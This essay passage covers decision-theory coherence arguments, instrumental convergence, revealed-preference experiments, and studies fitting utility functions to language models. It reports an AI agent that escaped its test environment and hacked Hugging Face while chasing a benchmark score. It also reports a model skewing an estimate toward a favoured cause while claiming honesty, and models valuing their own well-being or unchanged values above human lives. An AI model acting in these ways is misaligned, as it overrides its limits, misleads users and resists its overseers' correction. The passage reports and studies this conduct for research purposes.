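### Would training supply the goal?

On one reading, the theorems assume an agent that already has goals and show how it should deal with uncertainty, and were never meant to show that an agent has goals. One reviewer of Shah's argument thought Eliezer Yudkowsky had meant this all along. This reading fits Yudkowsky's example of Robert, the hospital administrator, who is assumed to care about saving lives. Shah agrees that this is what the theorems show, but believes many readers came away with the stronger claim that they show an agent has goals.

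Yudkowsky criticised Shah's construction in a comment posted some time after July 2026. He considered an agent that has circular preferences among three fruits and pays a cent for each swap. We could defend the agent by saying that it has an infinitely strong preference for histories with circular trades. Yudkowsky replied that training would eliminate such a preference. AI developers use *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a higher score. If the score depends on later outcomes, a system that keeps trading in circles will score badly. He thinks natural selection worked similarly on animals, which in daily life mostly behave as if they ranked the things they want.

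Yudkowsky gave the example of the break-in at Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an agent running on OpenAI's models pursued a cybersecurity benchmark so aggressively that it escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, said that the agent had done what it was asked, but by cheating. We can predict such behaviour much better by supposing that the agent was pursuing a high score than by inventing a utility function that rewards exactly the actions it took, so it passes Fernandez's test.

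Another participant answered Yudkowsky that the argument from training is sound, but that it adds the premise Shah had found missing. The case for expecting dangerous behaviour has two parts:

1. Outcomes are what matters to the agent.
2. If outcomes are what matters to an agent, and it is competent enough, it will behave in dangerous ways.

Training that rewards later outcomes is a reason to believe the first part, but the axioms are not. The axioms allow an agent to want, above all, to act at random and avoid planning ahead. Such an agent could satisfy that desire perfectly without being dangerous in the way the argument describes.

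The same participant imagined teenagers playing a pretend stock market in class. They don't care about ending the lesson with lots of fake money, and only want the prices to match their favourite numbers, such as 69 and 666. They would therefore leave easy profits untaken. Somebody else objected that these pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who traded more consistently. This objection is close to Alchian's argument about firms and has the same limits. It applies only if at least a few players make money, on purpose or by luck, and it can predict who will control the market but not what the others want.

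Training doesn't guarantee that an agent will care only about outcomes. If the people who grade an AI also penalise it for deleting files without permission, it may learn to treat doing so as forbidden, whatever the results. It would then resemble the executor who pays the dead man's money to the ghost society although she thinks giving it to the hospital would lead to a better outcome.

The distinction between states and histories matters less here than it may seem. An agent that wants as many years of peace as possible over the next century has a preference about a history, and it still needs to steer the future. As one forum participant noted, the argument starts to fail only if the agent has strong preferences about its immediate actions that outweigh its preferences about their consequences.

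### Do different goals share means?

If an agent does care about outcomes, we may be able to predict some of its behaviour without knowing which outcomes it cares about. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with many different goals would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against changes and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed this idea, calling it *instrumental convergence*. For example, the profit seeker and the life-saver have different goals for the drug company, but both might want a second laboratory.

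This applies only to agents that can use more resources to get more of what they want. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved a formal version that assumes extra resources let the agent reach a strictly higher utility. The twitching robot doesn't meet this condition because its utility is already 1 and no resources could raise it.

The researcher Alex Turner studied what happens if we choose an agent's goal at random. Suppose one door leads to a single ending, and a second door leads to a room from which the agent can choose any of three other endings. If we draw a utility for each of the four endings independently from the same continuous distribution, the best ending is behind the second door three times out of four. For most goals, the agent therefore does better by choosing the door that keeps more options open.

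This result depends on how we describe the outcomes. If the agent could do any of three dances behind the first door, and we counted each dance as a separate outcome, there would be three outcomes behind each door and neither door would have an advantage. So if an agent's goals are about complete histories, including its own movements, it may have no general reason to seek resources.

In a 2024 paper, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow also considered agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that they would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve their current desires, and give them more choices later. He found no bias toward the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that his results only weakly support Bostrom's fears about advanced AI. But developers train AI systems to do useful work rather than choosing their goals at random, and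 money and computing power often help with that work.

In 2025 Tarsney argued that the idea that power is useful for many goals has some truth, but may not help us much in predicting what an agent will do. We can't always tell which of an agent's options would give it more power unless we know what it wants. For instance, owning a newspaper and owning a hospital let a person do different things, and neither plainly gives more power. Tarsney thinks the idea is more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

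## What do tests on people and AI systems show?

Most of the agents discussed so far are imaginary, but researchers have tested real people and AI systems. The same experiment can measure both how consistent a subject's choices are and what the subject is trying to get.

### Looking for cycles in real choices

If someone picks one option when they could have afforded another, economists say that they have *revealed* a preference for the first. Suppose Nadia twice divides 60 tokens between herself and a stranger, and the tokens' value changes between the two decisions:

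| | A token she keeps | A token she passes | Her division | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | 2 points | 1 point | Keeps 10, passes 50 | 20 for her, 50 for the stranger |
| Second decision | 1 point | 2 points | Keeps 50, passes 10 | 50 for her, 20 for the stranger |

In the first decision, Nadia chose 20/50. She could have reached 50/20 by keeping 25 tokens and passing 20, with 15 tokens left to make both people better off, so she seems to prefer 20/50 to 50/20. But in the second decision she chose 50/20, when she could have reached 20/50 using 45 tokens as well. No utility function that rises when either person gets more points fits both choices.

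If she had chosen 70/25 in the first decision and 25/70 in the second, her choices would not conflict, because she couldn't have afforded either result in the other decision. She would just be giving more when giving is cheaper.

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a utility function fits a finite set of such choices if and only if they contain no cycle of this kind, however long. Economists call this condition the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that many different utility functions may fit the same choices.

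The test checks whether Nadia's choices fit a utility function over bundles, such as pairs of payoffs, not whether she maximises expected utility. She faces no gambles, so she has no opportunity to violate independence, and her utilities only have to put the bundles in the right order.

Afriat also proposed an index that measures how serious a violation is by how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove the cycle. Nadia could have bought each rejected result with 45 of her 60 tokens, so her index is 0.75. A consistent person scores 1, and researchers often tolerate anything above 0.95.

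### Giving money to strangers

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, ran this test on 176 economics students. Each student made eight decisions, or eleven in the last session, about dividing 40 to 100 tokens with an anonymous classmate. A token was worth between one and four points, depending on the decision and on who got it, and each point was worth ten cents. The experimenters picked one decision at random and paid both people accordingly.

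Eighteen students violated at least one version of the test. For fourteen of them, a tiny change in their choices would have removed the violations, and only three scored below 0.95. So over 98 per cent were consistent, or very nearly so. The test wasn't trivially easy to pass. When Andreoni and Miller simulated people who chose at random, 78 per cent failed with eight decisions and 95 per cent with eleven.

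The students were much less alike in what they wanted. Some of them followed one of three simple rules exactly, and Andreoni and Miller assigned the rest to whichever rule was closest to their choices:

| Type | What the student maximises | Followed the rule exactly | Exact and nearest matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Their own payoff | 40 | 47.2% |
| Equalising | The smaller of the two payoffs | 25 | 30.4% |
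| Total-maximising | The sum of the payoffs | 11 | 22.4% |

The percentages cover all 176 students, including the few inconsistent ones. In Nadia's second decision, a purely selfish student would take 60 points and leave the stranger none. An equaliser would give each person 40, and a total-maximiser would give the stranger 120 and take nothing. A student who followed any of these three rules would pass the test, so we can't tell from a pass which of them a student follows.

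Even generous students responded to prices. Students with 40 tokens to divide gave away 3.4 on average when a token was worth four times as much to themselves, and 14.8 when it was worth four times as much to the other person.

Some students gave up money to make a stranger poorer. In the last session, Andreoni and Miller also fixed the division of the tokens and let 34 students choose what each token was worth, from nothing to ten cents. If a student had 10 tokens and the stranger had 130, lowering the value cost the student a little and the stranger a lot. Eight students lowered the value at least once, mostly when the stranger had more tokens. Four of the eight still made choices that fit a utility function, though not one that always rises with both payoffs.

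Andreoni and Miller conclude that altruism is rational, by which they mean consistent. Their figure of 98 per cent probably overstates how consistent people are in general, because dividing money between two people is a simple task. They mention an earlier experiment by Reinhard Sippel with eight goods, from Coca-Cola to video games, in which 95 per cent of participants violated GARP.

### How consistent are people about risk?

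Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, applied the test to risky choices in a large Dutch sample. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided tokens between a blue account and a red one, at rates that changed from round to round. Only one account, chosen by chance, would pay out. A cautious person who always put the same amount in both accounts, to be sure of getting it, could be perfectly consistent, and so could a bold person who always put everything in the account with the better rate.

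Consistency varied a lot. According to Choi and colleagues' 2011 working paper, it was higher among men, younger people, and people with higher incomes or more education. An increase of one standard deviation in the consistency score went with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes, education, families and tolerance for risk. This fits the idea that inconsistent choices waste money. But the study doesn't show that becoming more consistent would make anyone richer, because some other trait, such as care with numbers, could help people both score well and save.

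Participants could also pass this test without maximising expected utility. Someone who follows Buchak's rule and squares each probability would give the better of two equally likely results a weight of 1/4 and the worse one 3/4. Their choices would contain no cycles, because they would maximise a function of the two account balances. But the same person may well make Allais's choices, which violate independence.

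Random slips make it hard to tell how often people's preferences violate independence. Suppose someone who maximises expected utility prefers the safer option in both of Allais's pairs, but slips at random and picks it only 70 per cent of the time. The difference in expected utility is the same in both pairs, so we can assume that slips are equally likely in each. This person would choose the safer option first and the riskier one second 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 per cent of the time, and do the reverse another 21 per cent of the time. Their choices would break the axiom in 42 per cent of trials even though their underlying preferences satisfy it. But such slips would make the two combinations equally common, so they can't explain why one would be much more common than the other.

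Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the Allais paradox "a fragile empirical finding". The paradox tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters list each prize with its probability instead of describing a gamble in stages. It tends to reverse when the risky gambles split their probability equally between the best and worst prizes.

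The rate at which people make the Allais choices varies. This only partly helps expected utility theory, since people who show the reverse pattern also violate independence. But it suggests that a taste for certainty, the usual explanation of the paradox, is not a stable feature of how people choose.

### Fitting utility functions to language models

Researchers can ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to compare far more pairs of outcomes than a person would tolerate. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

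The answers to a repeated question sometimes differed, so Mazeika and colleagues assumed that a model's utility for an outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcome x has an average utility of μ(x) and a variance of σ²(x), the probability that the model picks x over y is

Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

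They fitted these numbers to some of a model's choices and used them to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. Their fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

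Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured the gaps between utilities by asking which gambles an agent would accept. Mazeika and colleagues inferred them from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, which may give different numbers. They therefore also asked models about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models. This trend is better evidence for expected utility than the lack of cycles, but it doesn't show that any model satisfies the axioms.

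The fitted utilities also revealed some values that are disturbing but not inconsistent. Mazeika and colleagues compared lives in different countries by fitting a curve for each country, U = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives saved, and working out which numbers had equal utility. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist's. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The model may deny favouring any country's people when asked directly.

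Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, looked at attitudes to risk. They asked twelve models, all answering without a chance to reason first, to choose between investments with different average returns and standard deviations. They scored an investment with average return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percentage points, as

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

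where a larger β means more aversion to risk. Every model was risk-averse, but their values of β ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one investment returns 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. The boldest model should choose the second and the most cautious model the first. Yet the models were nearly all consistent in their rankings, with between 86 and 100 per cent of the relevant triples free of cycles.

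Researchers can also change what a model prefers. Buchanan and Foster trained one model towards two different attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched each target. Mazeika and colleagues trained the same model to choose as a simulated assembly of American citizens would, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. So developers can change a model's goals without making it less consistent.

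### Do the answers depend on how we ask?

When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. In support, they found that averaging over both orders made the utilities fit much better. Buchanan and Foster found a similar bias in several models, which picked the same letter almost every time when offered two identical investments. This doesn't reduce returns, because the options are the same.

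Their other result is harder to explain as indifference. Adding a third investment that was worse than the other two changed the models' relative chances of picking those two, sometimes greatly. Sen's dinner guest also chose differently depending on the menu, but did so out of politeness, and it is hard to think of a similar rule that would justify the models' behaviour. The order of preference usually stayed the same, so the effect matters most when two options are almost equally good.

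Mazeika and colleagues had found that translating the questions, rewording them or adding typing errors made little difference. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues made a larger change. They asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, because outcomes such as nuclear war rank near the bottom in nearly any context. But 60.8 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

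The rates at which models traded outcomes changed even more. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" at zero and measured these rates as ratios of other outcomes' distances from zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

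We could make these choices consistent by treating "a death prevented, according to a school essay" as a separate outcome. But a death is no less bad because somebody is writing an essay about it, so this defence looks more like Herb's than Maurice's. A better defence is that the model is predicting what such an essay would say rather than reporting its own preferences. Trhlik and colleagues don't try to separate these explanations. Either way, a ranking from one context is weak evidence about what the model will choose in another, especially when the outcomes are close.

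### Does a good fit show that a model wants anything?

Mazeika and colleagues needed only two numbers per outcome to predict a model's choices among 500 outcomes, which form 124,750 possible pairs. A model that answered arbitrarily would not be so predictable. The fit is therefore more informative than a utility function invented after the fact, which we can produce for any behaviour, including the twitching robot's.

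Still, a judge at a dog show could rank 500 dogs without a cycle and not care which one wins. To find out whether the judge wants a particular dog to win, we would have to see whether they do anything to help it. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to this by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. But answering these questions still meant judging which outcome is better, which the dog-show judge could also do without caring who wins.

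Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models would work harder for what they prefer. They told each model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The entries were essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. Each of 8,400 pairs matched an entry written for an outcome the model had ranked high with an entry written for an outcome it had ranked low. Other language models, which didn't know about the outcomes, judged which entry was better. The entries for preferred outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

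The models were able to do better. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea for effort to the instructions, their entries won 76.8 per cent of the time. Outcomes could also affect how well the models did, since entries for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no cause attached. That could mean the models cared about the harm, or only that their developers had trained them to resist harmful requests.

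In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found more signs of wanting, including in newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. In one task, a user asks for the most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions that a donation will go to a good cause if the estimate is below 40 million and to a bad cause otherwise. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while insisting that its answer was honest. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side of the threshold helped the good cause.

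In most of these tasks, Betley and colleagues inferred a model's values from the bias itself, so the bias isn't independent evidence that the model had those values. They avoided this problem in another task by first asking models which leisure activities they preferred and then, in a separate conversation, asking them to pick one of two activities at random for a user. Many models picked their preferred activities more often, even when they had a tool for making random choices. In a smaller experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Many of the biases were small.

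These findings don't necessarily contradict Zhou and Ackerman's. In the giraffe task, the model can secure the donation by changing one number, whereas writing a better essay only improves its chance of winning. The two teams also tested different models, and Zhou and Ackerman tested none from Anthropic.

Andreoni and Miller used the students' utility functions to predict how much people would give in other laboratories' experiments, and the predictions were close. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, they predicted that between 6 and 22 per cent of choices would be cooperative, and 20 per cent were.

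Language models have so far done worse on this kind of check. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to standard questions about preferences with their choices in strategic games. The models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment when answering the questions than when playing the games. Watching such a model play would therefore be a better way to predict how it will play than asking what it prefers.
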